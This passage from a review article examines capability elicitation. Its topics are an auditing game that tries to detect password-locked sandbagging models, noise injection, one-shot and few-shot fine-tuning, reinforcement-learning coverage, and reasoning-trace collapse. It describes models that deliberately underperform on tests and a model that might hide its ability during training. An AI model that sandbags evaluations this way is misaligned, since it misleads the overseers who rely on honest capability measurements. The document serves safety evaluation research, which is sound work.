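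Reading transcripts had worked better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. The red team made one sandbagger, Tarun, by training it on the answers of a model told to make mistakes. Tarun's programs contained pointless errors, such as dropping the last row of a table, and the blue team gave it a 91% probability of sandbagging. Another sandbagger, Beren, was trained on weaker models' real mistakes, and the blue team gave it only 49%. A data gap also produces real mistakes, so transcripts are unlikely to separate a benign model from a sandbagger like Beren. Looking for suspicious patterns also led to false accusations. An automated analyst examining Baobab's science answers treated the model's score of 49.9% as a possible sign of calibration because it was so close to half.

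The blue team also used probes it had trained to detect dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak and did not detect Oak's sandbagging. The blue team had little confidence in the method and mostly disregarded its correct signal about Cedar.

### What one correct demonstration did

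For the second phase, the blue team found a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, could answer and the suspect model usually could not. It trained the suspect repeatedly on Claude's solution to that single question, then gave it the whole test again. Taylor and colleagues completed the missing combinations after the game. Training on one demonstration restored both sandbaggers' performance on every task where they had been underperforming, and it also improved some benign models.

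| Model | Test | Before training | After one demonstration | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Hacking puzzles | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Oak (sandbagging) | Hacking puzzles | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (benign) | GPQA Diamond | 55% | 65% | – |
| Reference model (benign) | BIG-Bench Hard subset | 61% | 71% | – |
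| Maple (benign) | Tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |
| Baobab (benign) | Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | – |

The blue team kept accusing Baobab of deliberate underperformance because it gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond. The reference model's 10-point gain on a subset of BIG-Bench Hard was even more awkward, because the team knew that this model was benign. Some of each gain may be luck, since the researchers kept the stage of training that scored best on the test. The tic-tac-toe gains are less surprising because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

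Oak's result was misleading in a different way. The password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, but the demonstration raised it by 36. Before the red team's training, the model had scored 56%, so the training had apparently damaged Oak's performance as well as locking it. The demonstration seems to have both repaired the damage and removed the lock. An evaluator who attributed the whole 36-point gain to sandbagging would have overestimated the sandbagging nearly threefold.

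In hindsight, a threshold of 15 points would have separated the two groups if the blue team had ignored tic-tac-toe. No benign model gained more than 10 points on the other tests, while Cedar gained 17 on the reasoning problems and 28 on the hacking puzzles. But the same threshold might fail badly in another audit. The red team did not deliberately give any benign model a data gap, and a model with a real one could improve as much as Cedar did. GPT-4o, for example, played chess far better after a few worked examples and a change of format. The tic-tac-toe results may show the same problem. When the blue team added an example game to Maple's prompt, its score rose to 48%. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the example helped partly by showing Maple how to use the tools correctly.

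### Whether the improvement spreads to other tasks

The blue team hoped that demonstrating one task would improve a sandbagger on other tasks by turning off a general habit of underperforming. A benign model would presumably learn only about the demonstrated task. Cedar's results fit this idea well. After training on one GPQA Diamond solution, it gained 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 points at tic-tac-toe, where it reached 100%. Tic-tac-toe demonstrations were the only ones that didn't help it much on other tasks.

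Oak did not fit this pattern. A demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard raised its score on that test by 7 points, but not its score on the hacking puzzles. After seeing no improvement on the puzzles with BigCodeBench demonstrations either, the blue team lowered its overall suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%. The team had no time to train Oak on a hacking demonstration, which would probably have exposed Oak's deliberate underperformance.

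The benign reference model did not fit the expected pattern either. One programming demonstration raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by about 10 points, as much as a demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard itself. A broad improvement can therefore come from a model that was sandbagging on many tasks or from an honest model that has learned a generally useful way of answering. A narrow improvement is consistent with selective sandbagging, but also with data that lack a particular kind of example.

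### Adding noise to the model

Noise injection doesn't need any demonstrations. Tice and colleagues, who introduced it as a test for sandbagging, add small random numbers to a model's parameters and run the evaluation again. In an honest model, this should do little except damage. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the skill, and the score then rises. They increase the noise in small steps and calculate the improvement ratio

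$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score at any level of noise. A model whose score rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. Because $m$ is the best of many attempts, an honest model will often get slightly more than 1 by luck.

In the original results, ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging ones, so the two groups did not overlap. Mistral Large had a ratio of 1.52 with the note that discouraged high scores and 1.08 with the reversed note. In most of the other cases, however, the researchers had instructed the model to answer wrongly. The model with the ratio of 10.3 must have scored below 10% without noise, since no score can exceed 100%. If noise made such a model guess, its score on questions with four options would rise to about 25%. A large ratio can therefore show that a model was avoiding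 right answers, but it does not establish that the model's full ability has returned.

Taylor and colleagues got ratios of about 2 when they tried a version of the method on models instructed to underperform. The effect was much weaker on Cedar and Oak. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. These ratios would raise a score of 50% to 54.7% and 51.9%, respectively. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent from task to task, so it would be little help in judging a single result.

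They then compared each ratio with how far the model had fallen below its original version on the same task. The two were strongly correlated ($r = 0.74$), and the pattern was similar whether or not the researchers had supplied the password. Noise thus seems to reveal that a model is performing below its ability, but it doesn't distinguish a data gap from sandbagging.

Even this more modest use of noise is unreliable. Le and colleagues tested it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it recovered 0% to 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Tice and colleagues had found large ratios for two password-locked models of their own, so the result probably depends on the locking method. If a model fails to improve under noise, that is weak evidence that it is honest.

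### How often an improvement means sandbagging

Even a test that catches nearly every sandbagger can produce mostly false accusations if sandbagging is rare. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 5% of models sandbag. After one correct demonstration, 95% of sandbaggers improve noticeably, and so do 30% of innocent models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which improves was sandbagging is

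$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14%. Among 2,000 models, 95 of the 100 sandbaggers would improve, along with 570 of the 1,900 innocent models.

The same test is much better at ruling out sandbagging than at confirming it. Of the 1,335 models that did not improve, only 5, or about 0.4%, would be sandbaggers. This holds only if real sandbaggers respond to the demonstration as reliably as the hypothetical ones do.

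The auditing game had a far higher share of sandbaggers, two in five. With that share and the same success rates, 68% of the models that improved would be sandbaggers, so the method would look more convincing in the game than in an ordinary audit. To reach even 50% when 5% of models sandbag, the evaluator would have to reduce the share of non-sandbagging models that improve from 30% to 5%. A second test would help less if it responds to the same thing as the first. Demonstrations and noise can both improve a model that is underperforming for reasons other than sandbagging, so positive results from both aren't independent evidence.

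Testing whether a model's performance changes with the stated stakes might help more. A model with a data gap has no obvious reason to do better when a note about deployment is reversed, even if a demonstration would greatly improve its performance. But Taylor and colleagues' results with prompts suggest that the share of models that respond to such a change, despite not deliberately underperforming, may not be small.

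### Removing underperformance without explaining it

Taylor and colleagues conclude that underperformance may be easier to remove than to explain, because an evaluator can remove it without having to tell sandbagging models from benign ones. It does no harm if a benign model improves as well. They therefore recommend training models on correct demonstrations of the evaluation task before measuring dangerous capabilities. Oak's score of 64% after training is better evidence of whether it can solve hacking puzzles than its earlier 28%, whatever caused the difference.

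This is convincing for a single test, but evaluators still have reasons to want to know why a model underperformed. Repairing Oak's performance on BIG-Bench Hard did not improve its performance on the hacking puzzles. If the cause is a data gap, an evaluator can look for other tasks that lack examples. If it is sandbagging, the evaluator has to doubt the model's other results too, including those on tasks for which nobody has a correct demonstration. Taylor and colleagues add that to coordinate a response, people need evidence of whether models are scheming, and that better detection would help them check whether their elicitation has worked.

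The recommendation also rests on password-locked models, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a trained-in lock may be easier to undo than a model's own strategy. Cedar and Oak had learned to give weaker answers in certain conditions, perhaps without any goal that the low scores served. A model with such a goal might resist attempts to elicit its ability, or perform well during training and go on underperforming elsewhere. It could also be easier to catch because, unlike Cedar and Oak, it might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and an evaluator could read that reasoning.

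Le and colleagues' experiments give another reason for caution. They found a pattern of internal activity that identified a password-locked model's sandbagging almost perfectly, even on a different set of questions. But the pattern did no better than chance at identifying sandbagging that the researchers had induced in another way. They have not tested the method on sandbagging that arises unintentionally, and evaluators would have the fewest examples of that kind.

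## How many examples bring a capability out, and which ones?

When an evaluator suspects that a model has a skill it isn't showing, the usual remedy is to train it on demonstrations. The number needed varies widely, depending on what information the demonstrations have to provide and how clearly they provide it. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, one correct solution was enough to undo deliberate underperformance. Other researchers have needed a few hundred examples or a thousand, and training on one set of 100,000 made a model worse.

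### Why one example can be enough

A model trained on much of the web can respond to the same words in many ways. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A demonstration that answers "4" shows the model which kind of response the user wants. The model could already add, so it can then answer "What is 3 + 5?" with "8" without being shown that sum.

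Suppose the model has eight rules for responding, all equally likely to be right, and each gives a different answer to a certain question. The uncertainty about which rule is right is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. One example with that question and the right answer fits only one rule, so it reduces the uncertainty to $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. That rule also determines how the model should treat every other question of that kind.

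This works only if the question separates the rules. If all eight would give the same answer, the example removes nothing. If four rules give one answer and four give another, it removes one bit and leaves four rules to choose from. A yes-or-no question can sometimes remove all three bits. If only one of the eight rules answers "yes", and "yes" is correct, the other seven are ruled out at once. But this happens only one time in eight. The rest of the time the answer is "no", which removes a single rule and about 0.19 bits, so the average is only

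$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.19 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

An evaluator with few demonstrations should choose questions on which the model's plausible ways of responding differ, so that each answer helps show which one is wanted. Long answers also help, because a complete program shows the expected language, layout and standard of work, whereas the correct letter on a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options gives at most two bits of information.

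### When the examples leave parts of the task out

One example is much less useful if the task has parts that the model must learn separately. Donoway and colleagues describe two simplified cases. In the first, the examples come from only one slice of the task. If the slice makes up a share $\pi$ of the questions, and learning its rule lowers the loss there by $\Delta$ bits, the average loss over the whole task falls by

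$$\pi \times \Delta.$$

If the examples cover only a tenth of the task and produce a gain of 1 bit there, the average improvement across the whole task is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ bits. A gain of 1 bit doubles the probability that the model gives the right answer, for instance from 25% to 50%. But on the other nine tenths the probability stays at 25%, however many more examples are added from the same tenth.

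The second case is a task with many necessary parts, where the model needs to see each part at least once. Suppose there are 20 parts, equally common, and the examples arrive at random. The first example always shows a new part. When $k$ parts are still missing, the chance that the next example shows one of them is $k/20$, so the average wait is $20/k$ examples. Adding up the waits gives

$$20 \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{20}\right) \approx 72.$$

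If a task has 20 parts, somebody who knows them can cover them all with 20 examples, one for each. Twenty random examples would cover only about 13 parts on average, even if all the parts were equally common. Once 19 parts are covered, finding the last one takes another 20 random examples on average, and a 95% chance of covering all 20 parts takes about 117 in total. Real tasks usually need more because some parts are rarer than others. A part that appears in 1% of examples takes 100 random examples on average to find.

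Both calculations assume that learning one part doesn't help with the others. Donoway and colleagues connect the many-part task with teaching, where the model has to learn each part. If a model has already learned all 20 parts and something general is suppressing them, a single example might bring them all out.

### What it takes to unlock a locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues could test this because they had hidden the skills themselves. They password-locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password, on varying numbers of demonstrations, going over each set many times. GPT-4 produced the demonstrations for programming and mathematics.

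On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because an MMLU answer is only a letter, which gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize.

Fine-tuning fell short when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The password-locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous weapons and hacking skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They argue that their result weakens what one can conclude from such tests.

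The other shortfall came despite good demonstrations, on the task of explaining mistakes in code. Training on the reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train the strong behaviour on this task, and the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely. When they used the strong model's answers instead, the gap nearly disappeared. So the best demonstrations are ones the model can copy, and an evaluator can't always tell in advance which those are.

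Demonstrations of one skill often brought out others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task, such as one branch of mathematics or one level of difficulty, and tested them on the rest. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on demonstrations from every part. On MMLU it usually did too, though the results varied by subject. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either helped unlock the other. Much of this held even when each subject had its own password.

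Locking also spread across subjects. Models were weak even in a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking data, and demonstrations from that subject unlocked them no faster than usual. Training on poor answers in some subjects may therefore hide a model's skill in others.

### How much this resembles an ordinary data gap

Greenblatt and colleagues locked strong models by training them to imitate weak answers, and ordinary training on mediocre data can have much the same effect. A company that fine-tunes a good model on thousands of hurried answers from a help forum teaches it to answer the same way, even if the company doesn't intend to.

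One of their variations is especially close to a data gap. They trained a model to give strong answers to mathematics problems in English and weak answers to the same kind of problem in Spanish, with the formulas in a plainer notation. The model had never seen a good solution in that form. It was about as easy to unlock as a password-locked model, needing only a few good Spanish solutions.

But this model had practised strong answers in English, and Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about benign failures than about sandbagging. In a benign case, good answers may be further from what the model tends to produce, so it may need many more examples.

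They tested part of this worry with 18-million-parameter models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the functions properly first and acquired the lock afterwards. Others had the lock in their training data from the start, as a model would if its pre-training text were full of weak answers. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That was still a small number, but it comes from a toy task and models this small.

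Methods differed more on models with a more resistant lock. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind locked with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen prompts. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds, but steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining methods generally helped.

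Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the access to do it. Their result with steering differs from that of Park and colleagues, who found that steering revealed concepts in image generators well before ordinary prompts did. Those image generators had never learned to connect a prompt with a concept, while circuit-breaking interferes with a model's internal activity. Steering works on that activity, so it isn't surprising that its results differed between the two cases.

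### Reasoning from about a thousand examples

Locked models are artificial, but two experiments in early 2025 found that small sets of demonstrations could also bring out reasoning in a model that had never been locked. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems for American school students.

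Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected about 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. To narrow these to 1,000, they first removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then picked subjects at random and, within each subject, favoured questions for which Gemini had written long reasoning. To test whether selecting questions this way helped, they trained the same model on other selections.

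| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the full set took 394 GPU hours, compared with seven for the chosen 1,000 examples, and the results were hardly better. Choosing examples for variety alone did not improve the AIME score. A fifth set, made up of the 1,000 examples with the longest reasoning, scored highest on GPQA Diamond (59.6%) but only 90.4% on MATH500. On AIME, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between this set and the chosen set ran from 36.7 points lower to no difference.

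The evidence for careful selection is weaker than it looks in the table. AIME has 30 problems, so the difference between 36.7% and 50.0% is four problems. The evenly spread set's lower score on AIME is statistically significant, but none of the differences on GPQA Diamond are.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. They filtered tens of millions of problems for difficulty, then selected solutions that were well organized, explained the important steps and included repeated checks of the work. The model also improved on kinds of problems that weren't in the training set. None of the examples were in Chinese, yet its score on a Chinese school mathematics competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

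Training the same model instead on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with shorter solutions, lowered its average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3% and its AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. This is consistent with the idea that mediocre demonstrations can hide a skill. An evaluator who tested only the NuminaMath version would probably have judged it poor at mathematics, although 817 better examples raised the same starting model's AIME score to 57.1%.

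Ye and colleagues also varied solution quality and problem difficulty separately. When they trained models on the same 500 problems with solutions of five quality grades, the model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on the worst. When they kept the solutions similar but used harder problems, AIME scores rose by 16 points. The hardest problems came from earlier AIME exams, so the model trained on them had already seen the kind of question AIME asks. But that model also did best on MATH500, where the easier sets should have had the advantage because they came from the same collection as MATH500.

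Correct answers seem to matter less than one might think. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in Muennighoff and colleagues' chosen set to be right. They accepted this because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. This is compatible with Greenblatt and colleagues' results with Llama 7B, which seem to point the other way, because in both cases the model probably copied the way of working. Gemini's failed attempts at hard problems still show a model how to work at length and test its ideas, while a weak model's answers mostly show it how to work poorly.

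The small numbers of examples are a little misleading, though, because each example can be long. Ye and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per example, so hundreds of solutions can contain far more information than hundreds of multiple-choice letters. The model's score before training on these examples is also uncertain. It was 26.7% on AIME in Muennighoff and colleagues' table and 16.5% in Ye and colleagues'. Muennighoff and colleagues took the model's single most likely answer to each problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 random attempts, which may account for some of the difference.

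### What pre-training has to supply

Both teams agree that a few examples can do this only where pre-training has already covered the subject. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pre-training had exposed their model to a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated that ability. *LIMO* makes prior coverage a condition of its main hypothesis.

Ye and colleagues tested the condition by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same design and size as Qwen2.5, but its pre-training data were poorer, especially in mathematics and code. It reached 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. Most of this gap arose during the training, because the newer model gained about 40 points from a start of 16.5%, while the older one can't have gained more than 10. The two models had also been trained differently after pre-training,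 so pre-training may not explain the whole gap.

Later results fit the same pattern. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) gave several models with fewer than a billion parameters the same reasoning examples and found that those with stronger earlier training reasoned better afterwards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on as few as eight problems. One Qwen model trained only on graph problems improved by 21.0% on a general mathematics test. Llama models reached perfect scores on the training problems sooner, but they did this by memorizing them and learned little that carried over to other problems.

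*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the objection further and argues that pre-training sets the true ceiling on what a model can do, because later training can't elicit what was never there. That reason is true by definition if "elicit" means bringing out an existing skill. But the claim about a ceiling goes too far, because later training can also teach new skills, as it did in the experiments in *Bits That Count*.

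I think the objection is right about how far a few examples can go, but that doesn't make them less useful to an evaluator. If 817 examples take a model from 16.5% to 57.1%, the model already had most of what it needed. If the same examples leave another model at 10.0%, the evaluator still learns something, but less, because different examples might have suited that model better. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where good solutions are plentiful and answers are easy to check. A thousand good examples may help less in a subject that people seldom write about.

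### Filling a gap with demonstrations

These results suggest a way to repair a suspected gap and learn something about its cause. The evaluator first lists the parts of the task, then counts the examples of each part in the prompt and in any training data they can inspect. With a commercial model, the evaluator may have to guess where the gaps are by looking at which parts the model does unexpectedly badly on.

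Suppose a chemistry test has 20 types of question and eight of them have no examples. The evaluator writes demonstrations for some of these, or has a stronger model write them and an expert check them. The demonstrations should show the full working and use problems the tested model can't already solve. The evaluator can reasonably start with a few per type and add more only if the score is still rising, because Greenblatt and colleagues gained little between four and 512 demonstrations on most tasks.

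The evaluator can pick four of the eight question types at random for the demonstrations and use the other four only for testing. This makes the result much easier to interpret than writing demonstrations for all eight. Holding out individual questions isn't enough, because the model may learn a pattern that every question of one type shares. The table shows three invented outcomes, in percentage points.

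| Gain on the four types with demonstrations | Gain on the four types without | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | Something general, such as the answer format, was holding the model back on all eight |
| 30 | 3 | Each type needs its own examples, either to bring the skill out or to teach it |
| 3 | 2 | The demonstrations were unsuitable, or the model lacks the skill |

In the second outcome, the number of examples helps distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it, and excess description length would measure the difference more exactly. The evaluator should still expect to underestimate the model on the four types without demonstrations, and should write examples for those next. In the third outcome, it's worth trying demonstrations from another source before concluding that the skill is missing, since good explanations of code fully unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' model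 only when they came from a source it could imitate.

With only four types in each group, one unusual type can distort the average, so the evaluator should swap the groups, retrain from the original model, and check whether the pattern holds. A third training run, on new demonstrations of the 12 types that already had examples, would show how much the model improves from extra practice alone. This control matters because almost any training can raise a score. Greenblatt and colleagues saw slight improvements on two of four tasks even when they trained locked models on the weak model's own answers.

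### Teaching the test

Demonstrations can raise a score without revealing any skill if they give away the answers. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests whether models can interpret measurements of solid materials, includes worked examples in the prompt. In early trials, models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of working out their own. The benchmark therefore ensures that the answer to a test question never matches the answer to an earlier example, so that copying does not earn a mark.

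Fine-tuning carries the same danger on a larger scale. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared eight consecutive words or word pieces with a test question. This catches copies but can miss problems that are solved the same way but with different numbers, which is another reason to hold out whole types of problems.

The demonstrations may also teach the model a real skill it didn't have. That isn't a problem if the evaluator wants to know what a misuser could achieve with the same effort, since the misuser could write the same demonstrations. But the evaluator would be wrong to report that the model had the skill before the demonstrations.

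### Damage to a model's own reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Most existing collections of examples contain only questions and finished answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions and answers without traces, and regularly checked whether the models still produced a complete trace.

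Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing any usable traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy on those questions continued to rise, to between 50% and 57%. An evaluator who looked only at the chemistry score would have called the training a success. The damage also extended to school mathematics problems, where Qwen3-8B produced a valid trace only 60% of the time and got 80% of the answers right. It was right 98% of the time when it produced a trace, which implies that it was right only about half the time without one. The missing traces may not explain the whole difference, because the model may have lost its trace mainly on harder problems.

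An evaluator who fills a gap in chemistry can create a new one in mathematics. The model may still be able to reason well but do so less often, which makes this another case of benign under-elicitation.

Small details of format had large effects. Some training sets include an empty marker where the reasoning would go, while others omit the marker. On chemistry, one Llama-based model kept valid traces 71% of the time with the marker and never without it, which was its default format. Qwen3-8B was more stable without the marker, although its default was to include it.

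Twist and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps the empty reasoning section in the examples but excludes it from the loss, so that training doesn't teach the model to leave it empty. The other has a stronger model write the missing reasoning traces. Both largely preserved the reasoning of Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B on mathematics and programming. Qwen3-8B also scored higher on chemistry with the added traces, peaking at 55%, compared with 44% to 47% for versions of the first method.

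Evaluators can't assume that either remedy will work. Olmo-3-7B, the fourth model, did worst with the added traces and afterwards completed its reasoning on only 22% of the mathematics problems. Evaluators who fine-tune a reasoning model should therefore measure how often it still produces a complete trace, and retest it on subjects the demonstrations didn't cover.

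## Can trial and error replace missing examples?

Demonstrations can fill a gap only if somebody can write them. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs problems and a grader, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, but no demonstrations. It reinforces attempts that succeed, so the model must already succeed occasionally.

### How a grader brings out a skill

Suppose a model usually misreads an unusual chemical notation and answers only one question in 20 correctly. During reinforcement learning, it makes several attempts at the same question, with enough randomness that they differ, and training shifts it towards the correct ones. In most of the correct attempts, the model will have read the notation properly, so it becomes more likely to do so in other questions too. The next round of training then produces more correct attempts to reinforce.

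GRPO, a widely used form of RL for language models, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ (1 if it is correct, 0 if not), the strength of the push towards or away from that attempt is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. With eight attempts, this gives the following values.

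| Correct attempts | Push for each correct attempt | Push for each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

When only one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, training strongly reinforces that attempt. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes filtering out both kinds of problem during training for this reason.

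### When every attempt fails

At a success rate of 5% per attempt, 64 independent attempts all fail only $0.95^{64} \approx 4\%$ of the time. At 0.1%, they all fail 94% of the time, and doubling the number of attempts to 128 lowers this only to 88%.

Training on many problems helps. If a model made 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it would solve about 62 of them at least once. Learning from those successes might raise its success rate on the other problems, so training would be slow but could still make progress. If the chance of success were one in a million, however, there would be a 94% chance that all 64,000 attempts failed.

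When successes are rare, the grader also provides little information per attempt. A pass-or-fail verdict provides an average of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5% of the time, and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A written solution can provide far more, so one demonstration may achieve what thousands of attempts do not.

More attempts don't help if the success rate is exactly zero. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model never generates a correct answer.

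### How pre-training puts good answers within reach

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study when pre-training makes good answers likely enough for repeated attempts to find them. They call this property coverage, which is different from data coverage.

For a question $x$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the answer $y$ in the pre-training data and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability the model gives it. Their coverage profile is

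$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right].$$

This miss rate is the share of answers, drawn from the data, that are at least $N$ times as likely in the data as in the model. Lower is better. If an answer has a probability of 50% in the data and 0.1% in the model, the ratio is 500, so the answer counts as missed when $N$ is 64 but not when $N$ is 1,000.

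In a simple method called Best-of-N, the model makes $N$ attempts and a grader keeps the best. Chen and colleagues prove that this method succeeds if the model's coverage is good and can't succeed if it is poor. For RL methods like GRPO, they give no such proof and say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, which is consistent with the arithmetic of failed attempts.

Their main result is that ordinary next-word prediction tends to produce good coverage, even though nobody trains for it directly. With high probability,

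$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\log N} + C_{\text{coarse}},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Both terms on the right depend on how varied the family of possible models is, and both shrink as the number of training examples grows. The first also shrinks as $N$ grows. The bound has no explicit dependence on the length of the answers, while the usual measure of prediction error can grow with length.

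The theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the data exactly and that training finds the model that best fits the examples. To apply it to a particular task, Chen and colleagues also assume that the pre-training data contain good answers to that task with at least some minimum probability. This last assumption may well be false when the data lack the right examples.

Average prediction loss can hide poor coverage because it is a mean, while coverage depends on the worst cases. Suppose two models answer questions that each have one right answer. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 50% on every question, a loss of 1 bit. The second is perfect on 95% of the questions but gives the right answer a probability of about one in a million on the rest, a loss of 20 bits. Its average loss is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ bit, the same as the first model's. With 64 attempts per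 question, the first model would almost surely solve any given question, while the second would have almost no chance on one question in 20. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that prediction error fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and that coverage better predicted success when the model had many attempts.

Coverage is an average over questions, though, so even with a miss rate of 1%, the missed answers could all involve the same rare notation. Evaluators would notice this only if they measured success separately for each type of question.

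### Habits that let a model learn from its attempts

How a model works through a problem may affect how often it finds good answers. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave the same RL training to two models with three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$.

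Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, with four attempts at each problem, Qwen solved about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from around step 30.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before RL began, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom abandoned a failing approach.

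To find out whether the habits caused the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems that showed chosen habits. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these and then repeated the RL. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen, and it did just as well when every solution in the fine-tuning set showed the right habits but reached a wrong answer. Longer output alone didn't help. When the fine-tuning examples had empty reasoning or meaningless placeholders, Llama reached only about 30% to 35%. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped trying the useful habits.

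The examples changed how Llama attempted problems, and RL could then reinforce the attempts that succeeded. The wrong-answer result is strong evidence that the examples did not work by supplying solutions, and it fits Muennighoff and colleagues' success with reasoning examples that were often wrong.

Gandhi and colleagues' analysis of 200,000 documents found that these habits are uncommon even in mathematical web text. They therefore selected documents that contained the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After RL, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on similar documents without the habits improved little. This suggests that the first examples had done more than give Llama extra practice at Countdown. However, all of the RL used Countdown, which rewards trying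 a combination, checking it and trying another, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

### How much earlier exposure RL needs

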